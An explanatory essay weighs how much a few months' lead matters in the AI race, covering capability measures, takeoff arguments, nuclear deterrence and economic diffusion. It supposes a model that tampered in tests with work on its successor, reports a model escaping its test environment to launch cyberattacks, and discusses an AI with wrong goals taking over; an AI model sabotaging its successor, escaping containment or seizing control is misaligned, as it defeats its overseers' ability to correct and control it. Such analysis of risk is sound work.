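# How much a few months' lag matters in an AI race

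## What a lag of a few months is, and what a partial shutdown puts at stake

Companies, mainly in the United States and China, compete to build the most capable AI systems. A developer that holds back for safety gives its rivals time. Some people think a few months could settle who controls the technology, while others think hardly anyone would feel the difference a year later.

In a partial shutdown, some uses of an AI system stop while others continue. Suppose a developer's best model has tampered, in tests, with work on the system meant to replace it, and the engineers cannot tell whether this was a fluke or a settled tendency. For three months the developer stops training the successor and stops using the model in its own research, but keeps serving paying customers. It stops these uses first because a model that helps build its successor can sabotage the work or shape the next model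 to its own ends. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives this danger as one reason for keeping the newest models out of AI research. A model that answers customers' questions has fewer chances to do this kind of harm.

A pause is a temporary stop to work that advances capability. A developer can pause alone (a unilateral pause) or together with its rivals (a joint pause). The developer in the example has paused unilaterally, through a partial shutdown. Pacing means deliberately slowing the advance of the most capable systems without necessarily stopping it. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, called for something like this across the industry in 2026, after a run of hacking incidents involving AI agents.

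### What stops and what goes on

Training is the most visible thing to stop. It uses a great deal of compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that AI systems run on), and stopping it frees that compute for other work. The developer can use it to sell more service, which might raise revenue for a while, or to find out what is wrong with the suspect model.

Research slows down but need not stop, because the staff still have ideas, can still write code, and can fall back on an older model for help. AI Futures Project proposes a standing rule that companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least, say, nine months earlier. How much falling back slows research depends on how much the newest model adds. According to the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the evaluation organisation METR spent eleven weeks investigating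 that question at Anthropic and published its findings in November 2026. Employees using the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI, double the gain they had reported a few months before with an earlier model. If those figures are right, going back one generation would halve the benefit. But they are self-reports, partly from informal polls, and should be discounted heavily, since METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as a year earlier.

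Some progress also continues during a stop. AI Futures Project considers a strict version, in which a company must spend all its compute on serving outside customers, and still expects progress to continue in two ways. A company can generate training data before the stop and keep it for later, and its engineers can go on making existing models cheaper to run. Serving customers also creates records of what people asked for and how the model went about it. These could be used for training, so the group would have companies agree not to train on them. Without that agreement, the developer in the example would come back after three months with a stock of data and untested ideas, so it would probably have lost somewhat less than three months of progress, though nobody can say in advance how much less.

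What a developer believes it would lose by falling a few months behind partly determines how much evidence of danger it will want before it stops, whether or not that belief is correct. If it thinks a three-month lag could lose it the race, it will want something close to proof, which may come late or never. Suspicion is enough if it expects to lose only a few customers and have one disappointing quarter. The same goes for a government deciding whether to order a stop.

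### Lag, capability gap and catch-up time

The frontier is the set of the most capable AI systems at a given date. The leader is the developer or country at the frontier, and a laggard (a "follower" in some papers) is any that trails it. The leader changes often. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on one widely cited index of model ability. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra later that month. The blogger Zvi noted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Astra matched Fable 5.2 on a second index and trailed it on the first only when Fable ran at its most expensive setting. Which of the top companies leads can therefore depend on the index used and how much is spent running the model.

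People use "months behind" for several quantities. The lag is how long ago the leader had the laggard's present capability. If a company releases a model in June that is as good as the one its rival had in March, the company's lag is three months. The capability gap is the difference between the two at one moment, on some scale of capability. It depends on the lag and on how fast the leader improved in the meantime, so a three-month lag is a larger gap when the leader is moving faster. Catch-up time is how many months the laggard would need to catch up if the leader stopped.

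A laggard seven months behind would take seven months to catch a leader that had stopped advancing only if it moved at the leader's old speed without the leader's help, and laggards get a good deal of help. The newsletter ChinaTalk describes many routes for diffusion, the spread of a leader's advances to others. Researchers read blog posts about promising techniques and hear about others at parties in San Francisco. Specialised training data that a leader bought at a premium goes on sale months later for far less. Spies can steal a model. The most discussed route is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one.

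A follower that moves fast by copying the leader will slow down once there is nothing new to copy. ChinaTalk puts Chinese developers about six or seven months behind American ones, and thinks they would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not copy. AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Both are rough judgements, and the second comes from a group that argues for pacing. Even so, the length of a lead in months does not show how long the leader could stop without losing it.

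If the developer in the example makes no progress during a three-month shutdown, and its rivals advance at a constant speed whatever it does, a rival that starts two months behind ends a month ahead. A rival that starts seven months behind is still four months behind at the end. This second rival gains less than three months if its progress has depended partly on copying. While the developer keeps serving the suspect model to customers, rivals can distil from it and approach its level, but they cannot distil from a successor that hasn't been trained.

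### Three months as a distance

Converting a lag into a capability gap requires a scale, and two are in common use. One comes from METR, which times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives AI systems the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR stresses in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the time horizon measures how difficult a task the model can complete, not how long it can run unattended.

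Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so a lag corresponds to a ratio between the leader's horizon and the rival's, equal to 2 raised to the power of the lag divided by the doubling time. Estimates of the doubling time vary. METR (2026) found 196 days since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months. The last column below shows the horizon a rival three months behind would have if the leader's were eight hours.

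| Doubling time | Growth in three months | Rival's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (METR, from 2019) | 1.4 times | 5.8 hours |
| 131 days (METR, since 2023) | 1.6 times | 4.9 hours |
| Four months (Newsroom America) | 1.7 times | 4.8 hours |
| 89 days (METR, since 2024) | 2.0 times | 3.9 hours |

The rival can complete tasks almost three-quarters as long as the leader's on the slowest trend, and half as long on the fastest. Neither gap seems to make the rival a different class of machine, although at half the leader's task length it would fail at many tasks the leader could finish.

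A laggard with half the leader's time horizon might have been almost level in ability when horizons were a few minutes long, but at several hours the same ratio reflects a real difference in the difficulty of the tasks each can do. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that between about two and thirty minutes of human time, tasks hardly get harder for AI as they get longer. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

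Measurement error is also large compared with a lag of this size. In January 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. The top of that range is more than four times the bottom, a difference of about eight months of progress at a four-month doubling time. Models tested on the same tasks share some of the error, so METR can rank two models more confidently than it can estimate either one's horizon. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more; the rest were estimates. By May 2026, METR was warning that values above 16 hours were unreliable on its existing tasks.

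In November METR published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new tests include longer tasks and more open-ended ones. One test asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. A lead of a few months on tasks with checkable answers may therefore be weak evidence of a lead in choosing what to research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses data from inside OpenAI to argue that the length of real research task its systems could complete grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. If he is right, the benchmark overstates how much AI systems improve at real research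 in three months.

The other scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI. It combines at least four benchmark results per model, drawn from more than three dozen tests, into a single score. The scale fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to Globaia, which charts the index. Its zero point is therefore arbitrary, and only the difference between two models' scores is meaningful. Epoch estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared (models that work through a problem at length before answering). At that rate, it rises 3.5 points in three months. That is almost exactly the difference between GPT-5.2 Pro (155.1), which OpenAI released in December 2025, and GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6), released twelve weeks later. Epoch's 90% ranges for the two models overlap.

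The frontier also moves unevenly, which averages hide. It rose by 6 points in the three months or so between OpenAI's o1-mini and o1 in late 2024, but by only 2 in the next three and a half months. A developer that shut down during the first period would have returned to a gap three times as large as one that shut down during the second. The average rate has also risen. Epoch AI estimates it at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 since, so three months of progress went from 2 points to nearly 4. Anthropic's rate may have risen even more. METR's November report, as summarised by the Indian Express, estimates that the company's models have improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, a three-month shutdown would forgo almost six months of progress at the earlier rate.

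### What the answer depends on

These conversions don't show whether a gap of 3.5 points, or a horizon half as long, would be decisive. That depends partly on how long takeoff lasts, meaning the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human experts. AI Futures Project uses a year and a half as an example length for a similar period. Three months would be a sixth of a takeoff that long, half of a six-month one, and a small fraction of one that took a decade.

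A second factor is how much the leader gains by being first. At one extreme, it gains what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a technological and other superiority large enough to achieve complete world domination. At the other, the first company to reach some level of ability sells well until the next one arrives. The same lag could therefore be anything from a disappointment to a catastrophe for the loser.

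The third is whether leads grow through automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work that produces better AI systems. A small gap could widen on its own if a slightly better model speeds up its owner's research, which then produces an even better model. The gap could stay small or close if the gains run into bottlenecks or spread to rivals as quickly as they arrive.

People hold three main views on how much a few months matter. Some think a few months can decide the outcome, because whoever first automates AI research may get too far ahead to catch. Others think a few months hardly matter, because rivals catch up and the world takes years to absorb each advance. A third group sees a lead as spare time that the leader should be ready to use to make its systems safe.

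## The view that a few months can decide the outcome

The argument that a few months can settle who controls AI depends on takeoff being short. Nick Bostrom made this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014) by comparing the length of takeoff with the usual lag between competing projects. If takeoff is shorter than the lag, the leading project can complete its takeoff before the next project begins its own.

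Suppose the laggard is six months behind the leader. If takeoff lasts three weeks, the leader has a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task, for more than five months before the laggard's takeoff starts. If takeoff lasts a year and a half, the leader is a third of the way through when the laggard's takeoff starts, and the two takeoffs overlap for a year.

If takeoff lasts three weeks, it matters a great deal which project is first, but hardly at all by how much. Even on this view, a three-month delay would not always change the outcome. A developer six months ahead could shut down for three months and still finish first with time to spare, while one only two months ahead would lose the race.

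The claim that finishing first would bring control depends on a further argument about what a superintelligence could do for its owner. The best-known version of that argument is about war.

### Aschenbrenner's Gulf War comparison

In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner says he expects superintelligence to amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human ones. He thinks that if they worked on weapons, they could make a century of military progress in less than a decade, and that countries that had them would hold "complete dominance" over those that did not.

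Aschenbrenner's example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, roughly matched the American-led coalition in troops and tanks, and had plenty of time to dig in. But he estimates that the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. It had guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, and better sensors and tank sights. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

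Aschenbrenner compares the coalition's 20- or 30-year technological lead in the Gulf War to a lead in superintelligence of "a year or two or three". If a century of progress took a decade, ten times the normal pace, a lead of two or three years would equal the coalition's, but a six-month lead would equal only five years. The Gulf War gives no reason to think a five-year lead would have been enough.

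To get from years down to months, he adds Bostrom's assumption of a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and months might separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. He calls it "plausible" that a lead of "mere months" would then be decisive, even before the leading side had put its systems into wide use. That side might shut down its rival's forces by hacking, threaten the rival's leaders with small swarms of drones, or develop new biological weapons.

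Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would overcome even nuclear weapons, the obvious obstacle. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. But most of this requires production on an enormous scale, and he expects older militaries to become hopelessly outclassed "within a matter of years". Hacking is the main method he lists that a country might manage in months.

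He also thinks that American laboratories are so poorly secured that China could steal their methods, or even a finished model, and use them to start its own intelligence explosion. He proposes locking down the laboratories. Until that happens, a single theft could erase a lead of a few months, even if the leader never paused.

### The political version

Politicians usually make the claim without any account of takeoff. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's "AI czar", said in June 2026 that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." He was arguing against "an FDA for AI", a reference to the US agency that approves medicines before sale, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. A year earlier, he had estimated that China was three to six months behind, according to Reuters' *China nearly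 on par with US in AI, Trump official warns*. By his estimates, the US lead had grown by about three months.

A critic at the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours points out that Sacks, while in office, pushed to loosen restrictions on the chipmaker Nvidia's sales abroad. A shortage of chips accounts for much of China's lag, so by Sacks's own reasoning such sales could shorten America's lead by months. Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends selling to China as a way to keep Chinese developers on American technology. Selling to China might be good policy, but it is hard to reconcile with the belief that any single month could decide the race.

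Trump talks about winning the AI race outright. The day after Amodei published his 2026 call for pacing, Trump rejected the idea, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Yeni Safak's *Trump rejects AI slowdown, says 'whoever wins AI wins'*. National Herald's *Donald Trump touts AI lead, hits China and Europe on energy* reports that at a White House event in March he had linked dominance in AI to dominance on the battlefield, and that his energy secretary, Chris Wright, had said much the same. In November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that America would oppose anything "to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

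Trump has been less absolute when asked about a particular danger. In July, after an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and carried out thousands of cyberattacks, he said he was looking at controls but did not want America to "come in second to China". Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls*, also quotes him as saying that America was ahead "by a lot". If so, it could probably have held back a suspect system for three months and stayed ahead.

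It is also unclear what winning would mean, or whether there is a finish line, as MyJoyOnline's *AI superpower ambitions take centre stage as Trump and Xi meet* observes. Lizzi Lee, a China analyst quoted in the article, thinks China could gain great economic and political leverage by making capable AI cheap and available everywhere, even if America is ahead at the frontier. If she is right, a country could be first by several months and still miss out on much of what it hoped to gain.

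Anthropic's *2028* (2026) treats this more carefully, describing two versions of that year. In one, the United States has tightened its controls on chips and stopped Chinese companies from distilling American models. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and China will not match the big advances of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the other, the controls have gaps and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China then gains the practical advantage by putting its slightly weaker models to use faster.

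Anthropic calls that second situation "neck-and-neck", so even a company that worries a great deal about China counts a lead of a few months as hardly a lead. It also says that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. It thinks policy is urgent because decisions made in 2026 could determine the size of the lead two years later. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since it competes with the Chinese companies it wants to restrict, but its scenarios give little support to the idea that gaining or losing three months would decide the outcome.

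### Thirty years of progress in a few months

Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads AI Futures Project, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that one project could get decisively ahead even if takeoff lasts years and involves many projects at once. Many people expect this kind of takeoff and think it rules out a decisive lead. For the sake of argument, Kokotajlo accepted the AI researcher Paul Christiano's slogan that the future will be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". He still put the chance that a single project would gain the ability to take over the world at 30% or more.

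The argument, in the tidier form he gave it later, runs as follows:

1. During and since the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of all the others in technology could have conquered the world.
2. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, the lead that gives the same superiority shrinks in proportion, to somewhere between 3 years and 0.3 years.
3. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology today, and there could well be one in AI.
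4. The leader has a reasonable chance of keeping its lead for the few years that takeoff lasts.
5. So there is a reasonable chance that one project becomes able to take over.

Kokotajlo based his claim about conquest on military history. Iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He also used Elo ratings from chess, in which a player rated 400 points above another wins about 90% of the time. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have rated about 400 points above the whole world of 1910. These are thought experiments, and he says he is not a historian. No country ever got 30 years ahead of all the others, because several great powers were always close enough to keep one another in check.

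The arithmetic shows what his argument implies for a lag of a few months.

| Speed of progress, compared with the Industrial Revolution | What three months' lead is worth | What six months' lead is worth | Lead that is worth 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.5 years | 5 years | 3 years |
| 30 times | 7.5 years | 15 years | 1 year |
| 100 times | 25 years | 50 years | 3.6 months |

A three-month shutdown gives up a lead comparable to the one Kokotajlo thought decisive, but only near the top of Christiano's range. At the bottom of the range, it is equivalent to falling two and a half years behind, a gap that great powers have often closed.

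The hardest claim to defend was that the leading project would keep its lead. Kokotajlo imagined projects that can either publish each discovery or hoard it. Everyone can use the published discoveries, so the project that has hoarded the most has the most to work with. It pulls away from the second-place project even though the rest of the world combined discovers more. Rivals could form a coalition and withhold their discoveries from the leader, but he thought it would be hard to hold together.

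A leader that hoards its discoveries could still lose them to spies and leaks, or have to sell them because it needs money. Kokotajlo did not expect either pressure to grow 10 to 100 times stronger just because technology was moving that much faster. Spying still depends on people working their way into organisations, and the Soviet Union took four years longer than the United States to build an atomic bomb despite having spies in the American project. The AI company DeepMind had gone for years without a profit while its parent company paid its bills. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home and failed, but Kokotajlo thought a whole economy was much harder to seal than one company.

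### The mistake Kokotajlo found

He later withdrew the argument. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA is decisive strategic advantage), he wrote that he had made a "big mistake" about keeping the lead, and that none of the people who had attacked that step had spotted it. The mistake, which was unrelated to spying, was to confuse two measures of a lead: the number of ideas the leader has and its rival lacks, and the time the rival needs to get them.

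Suppose the leader has 120 ideas that its nearest rival lacks, and the rival gains 40 ideas a year. The lead is three years. If progress then speeds up tenfold for everybody, the rival gains 400 ideas a year, so the same 120 ideas are a lead of less than four months, and a three-year lead would take 1,200. Kokotajlo had carried a three-year lead over from the slow period into the fast one, where three years is worth thirty years of ordinary progress. But the leader's 120 ideas are still worth only three years of ordinary progress.

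The leader would keep its three-year lead if it made all its own discoveries and kept them to itself. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. He thinks it is more realistic that most of the leader's new ideas, say 90%, come from public work that its rivals can also use. That is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance between them still grows slightly, but the gap in time becomes much smaller. Theft and imitation would shrink it further.

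The correction matters more when more AI progress is shared, and it is unclear how much will be. Chinese companies have published many of their models, and 80,000 Hours says that most still release their best ones. Anthropic says that these companies are starting to keep their best models to themselves. If every company did that, there would be less shared progress. Kokotajlo guesses that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive advantage. He offers no calculation for this figure, and much depends on whether automated AI research would make the leader's own progress much faster than its rivals'.

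Kokotajlo still stands by his claims that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough and that such leads are common. More of his argument might hold if the ability to take over depends on the lead in ideas instead of the lead in time. When a reader asked whether it might, Kokotajlo replied "Maybe" and added that his model was "a bit janky". If power comes from having many inventions the other side cannot counter, a leader that hoards them could grow more dangerous even while its lead in months shrinks.

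The case is stronger for countries than for companies. Christiano agreed that a major power might pull ahead and win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress sped up. He did not think this was true of smaller entities such as companies. Kokotajlo answers that a company need not fight the American government if it can take it over from inside, using AI to help with lobbying and activism. He may be right, but a country's lead in weapons is little guide to how that kind of contest would go.

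### From a lead to control

The lead needed depends on what the leader wants to do with it. In *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, Kaj Sotala argues that an attacker need not be far more intelligent overall, as long as it has some offensive ability that overpowers the defences against it. Where attack is easier than defence, a small edge in one crucial skill, such as biological warfare, may be enough. He cites the security expert Bruce Schneier's point that a defender has to succeed every time, while an attacker has to succeed only once. Sotala is describing an AI that acts for itself and may not care about the people it harms, but even such an AI has to be able to rebuild whatever it depends on after the attack.

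A government trying to disarm a nuclear power is in nearly the opposite position. It has to find every submarine and launcher, because its opponent can retaliate with only a few surviving missiles. A small edge could therefore be enough to do terrible damage but far too little to gain control. Control would require broad and very reliable superiority, and the leader would have to be confident of it before trying anything. A lead of a few months could produce that only in the sort of takeoff Bostrom described.

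A short lead can matter a lot without deciding everything. Anthropic gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, a model good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, which it released to selected partners in April 2026. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, China's government could have used it to break further into American infrastructure. The lead of a few months gave defenders time to fix vulnerabilities before attackers had the same tool. It did not give anyone global dominance, but those fixes will remain in place after rivals catch up.

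The leader might also have to act quickly, because a decisive advantage can expire. If a rival six months behind keeps its pace, it will have in six months whatever the leader has today. The leader will have moved on by then, but the rival may have good enough defences to keep its missiles safe. To make the advantage last, the leader would have to stop the rival's project within those six months, by force or by a credible threat of it. A decisive advantage, as Kokotajlo uses the term, is an ability, and the leader may be too cautious or too decent to use it, or may try and fail. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years and did not stop the Soviet Union from building one.

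Acting quickly would mean relying on very new systems for the most dangerous thing a government could attempt. That is alarming for a developer whose best model has already tampered with its successor. Kokotajlo's first worry in 2019 was that an AI with the wrong goals, inside the leading project, would be the one to take over. A very short takeoff makes it riskier for the developer to stop, since it may lose its place in the race, and also riskier to continue, since the suspect system may be the one that wins.

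### What a rival would do

A rival that believes all this has a reason to interfere. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against racing on that basis in *The Manhattan Trap*. The title refers to proposals for an American superintelligence project modelled on the Manhattan Project, which a commission advising Congress had recommended that year. Katzke and Futerman grant the premises behind racing, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this and care above all about survival.

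They say the first premise requires military capability to leap extremely fast, because with gradual improvement other countries could keep up or step in. The new systems would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence. China or Russia would see an American project with those prospects as a threat to national survival even before it was finished. Either country might attack data centres and chip factories, by hacking or with conventional weapons, in the hope of keeping the war limited, or it might steal the model. Successful theft would end the American lead, but security good enough to prevent it would make an attack more likely.

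Katzke and Futerman see only three ways around this. Rivals might not realise what superintelligence means, but then America would have no reason to race them. America might keep its progress secret, which is unlikely for something that needs so much electricity and so many chips. Or rivals might hold off because they expected to win, but that requires a very close race in which no one has time for safety. In one war game they cite, the players who had fallen behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict.

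A lead of a few months is especially vulnerable to attack. Damage that delayed the project by six months would erase a six-month lead, even if the project survived.

Still, an attack on American data centres would risk retaliation from a nuclear power, and nobody knows whether China's leaders would take that risk over a technology whose effects they could only guess at. The paper also assumes, without arguing for it, that the advantage would be decisive, so it is no evidence that a few months matter. But it does make it hard to believe both that the advantage would be decisive and that the other side would do nothing while someone else acquired it.

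Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma. In their illustrative numbers, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each would hold back if it were sure the other would too, and would race if it weren't. Someone who expected to control the new system, and to escape attack while building it, would score racing alone much higher than 2 and might prefer it even to joint restraint.

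The paper also gives an example of how the dilemma can go wrong. Suppose America thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not. If the American government puts its own survival first and regards a Chinese superintelligence as no better than one that nobody controls, it will build one. It would hold back only if it had good evidence that China was doing the same.

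## The view that a few months hardly matter

People who think a few months hardly matter doubt that the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the rest, a premise Katzke and Futerman granted for the sake of argument. The doubters point out that a country a few months behind would have AI almost as good as the leader's and would still have its nuclear weapons, and that both countries would need years to put AI to full use.

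### Almost as good

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, ask how large a lead would have to be to be decisive. They define AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that at least matches the most competent humans at every kind of mental work, and they picture AI progress as a series of numbered levels. Advocates of racing seem to assume that at some level an AI lets its owner dominate everyone with weaker AI, even a rival one level down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think there may be no such level. They suggest that a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not one just behind it.

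If this view is right, a future AI could defeat any army that had only today's systems, but it might never be used that way because every serious rival would have a similar system by then. Arguments for a decisive advantage often compare powers that are far apart, as Kokotajlo did when he pitted the Germany of 1939 against the world of 1910.

This argument fails if AI progress is fast enough. If the leader gains one level of ability every three months, a three-month lag is one level. For the same lag to equal 15 levels, the leader would have to gain a level every six days. In a takeoff that fast, a rival only a few months behind would be far less capable.

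Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a very fast takeoff also makes people more likely to lose control of the leading AI. A government gains a decisive advantage only if the AI keeps doing what the government wants. This is a good reason not to want to win that way, but it does little to show that the lag wouldn't matter. The laggard would still face an AI far beyond its own, whether or not a government controlled it.

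They also expect theft, imitation and sabotage to keep rivals close together. They admit that none of this is conclusive, and that better security or a run of algorithmic improvements could still produce a large lead.

### Weapons and nuclear deterrence

Better AI does not immediately give a country a better army. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and think it unlikely that countries will quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the weapons that matter most, such as drones. Factories have to make them, and robotics has improved more slowly than software. A country that led in drone software for three months would add only three months' production to its existing stock of drones in that time.

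A country with far more and better weapons would still have to reckon with its rival's nuclear arsenal. The most important factor is the rival's second-strike capability, its ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed this in a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Winter-Levy pointed out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and that America's conventional forces are far superior too. America still cannot force Russia to give way on anything Russia cares about enough to risk nuclear war. America's advantage over Russia is much larger than the one a few months of AI progress would normally bring.

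Lalwani described three ways to take away a rival's second-strike capability. An attacker could destroy all of the rival's nuclear weapons at once, cut its leaders off from them, or build missile defences good enough to stop whatever survived.

Submarines are the main obstacle to destroying a nuclear arsenal all at once. The search area is tens of millions of square miles, and seawater blocks radar. Sound travels through it, but the sea is noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could combine faint signals from thousands of sensors, but the defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. A single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed one could lose everything it had hoped to gain.

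AI is more promising for finding missile launchers that move by road. The United States probably collects more satellite and signals data than its analysts can review, and AI could use it to greatly shrink the search area. But a country can cheaply defend its launchers by hanging netting over its roads, building decoys, or driving the launchers faster.

The attacker also needs near-certainty, which it can't get by testing because nobody can rehearse a disarming strike against the real target. If a country has 400 warheads and a surprise attack destroys 95% of them, 20 remain. James Fearon makes much the same case in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). According to the editors' summary, he argues that AGI will provide neither a reliable disarming strike nor a perfect defence, and that even a country with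 huge economic and conventional advantages could not safely invade a nuclear-armed equal.

The best reply is that AI could give a country an advantage through software alone. No attack can reach a command bunker 700 metres underground, but hackers might get into the networks that connect it to the missiles. Winter-Levy also noted that a country could, without anyone else noticing, use AI to get more out of intelligence it already collects. Rivals would see it filling the ocean with sensors or building a huge missile defence and have time to respond, but if it just got much better at reading satellite pictures, they might not know that they needed to move their launchers more often.

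He thinks the danger depends on whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than other countries can adapt. A fast takeoff could open what he calls a window of vulnerability. Even then, the leading country would have to test its new tools, rewrite its military doctrine and rehearse thousands of steps, which armed forces rarely do within months.

Govind Pimpale (2026) is less reassured. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, he says he thinks a large AI lead could make it possible to disarm a nuclear power, and in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* he argues that AI-assisted research could make such a strike practical. A country that could disarm every rival at once, without suffering unacceptable damage, would have a decisive strategic advantage. But he is writing about a large lead, and one of a few months would be enough only if the leader had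 time to build and deploy what its AI designed before its rivals caught up, or if it needed only software.

A short lead could still be dangerous because of what rivals fear. Lieutenant General John Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that AI able to find submerged submarines reliably could make a country less confident that it could retaliate. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, whether or not it is true. If so, a few months' lead could provoke the kind of attack Katzke and Futerman fear, even if it were far too short to win a war.

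### Use and invention

Most of the economic case rests on the time it takes to put a technology to use. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in 2025, Scott Alexander argues that the race has three levels: compute, the models trained with it, and the applications built on those models. He put America's compute at ten times China's, which he thought was worth one to two years. He expected the lead in models to follow from the lead in compute, since each country soon learns or steals the other's methods. He thought China's best chance was in applications, because it is better at advanced manufacturing and at building infrastructure quickly.

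On his account, China accepts being a year or two behind in models while it spends about ten years catching up in chips. Meanwhile, it hopes to put its weaker AI into factories, robots and drones while America uses its better AI to answer questions in data centres. If that plan is sound, a gap in frontier models that is three months longer or shorter would not change much.

Alexander uses this picture to estimate how much safety rules would reduce America's lead. The leading bills of the time asked the largest developers to publish their safety policies, test for dangerous abilities and report what they found. He estimates that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run such tests, spend roughly $5 million and $15 million a year. He allows $25 million for a large company, at most a thousandth of the $25 billion to $75 billion he expects GPT-6's training to cost. People at AI companies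 told him that complexity, staffing and delay would bring the real cost to about 1% of the training cost, and he adds perhaps another 1% for the next round of rules. If America could train a model 10 times as large as China's best without the rules, it could train one about 9.8 times as large with them.

The estimate covers modest rules, and a developer that stops training for months loses far more time. If a tenfold compute advantage amounts to a lead of one to two years, and equal proportional losses of compute shorten that lead by equal amounts, going from 10 to 9.8 sets America back three to six days. Three months is 15 to 30 times as long. On the same scale, a three-month national stop would be equivalent to cutting the tenfold advantage to between 5.6 and 7.5, a noticeable loss that would still leave America ahead. The other estimates put America's lead at months instead of years, so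 the same stop would leave it with a smaller lead.

A shutdown at one American company can set the country back less than a national stop would. If a second American company is only a few weeks behind and carries on, the country's lead shrinks by a few weeks at most. The government would then have little reason to care about the three months, though they might matter a great deal to the company that stopped.

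Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, described China's policy similarly in testimony to a US House committee in April. He said that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve the rest of the economy and are not aiming for AGI. A national programme called "AI Plus" promotes the use of AI in manufacturing, healthcare, education, scientific research and government services. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do talk about AGI.

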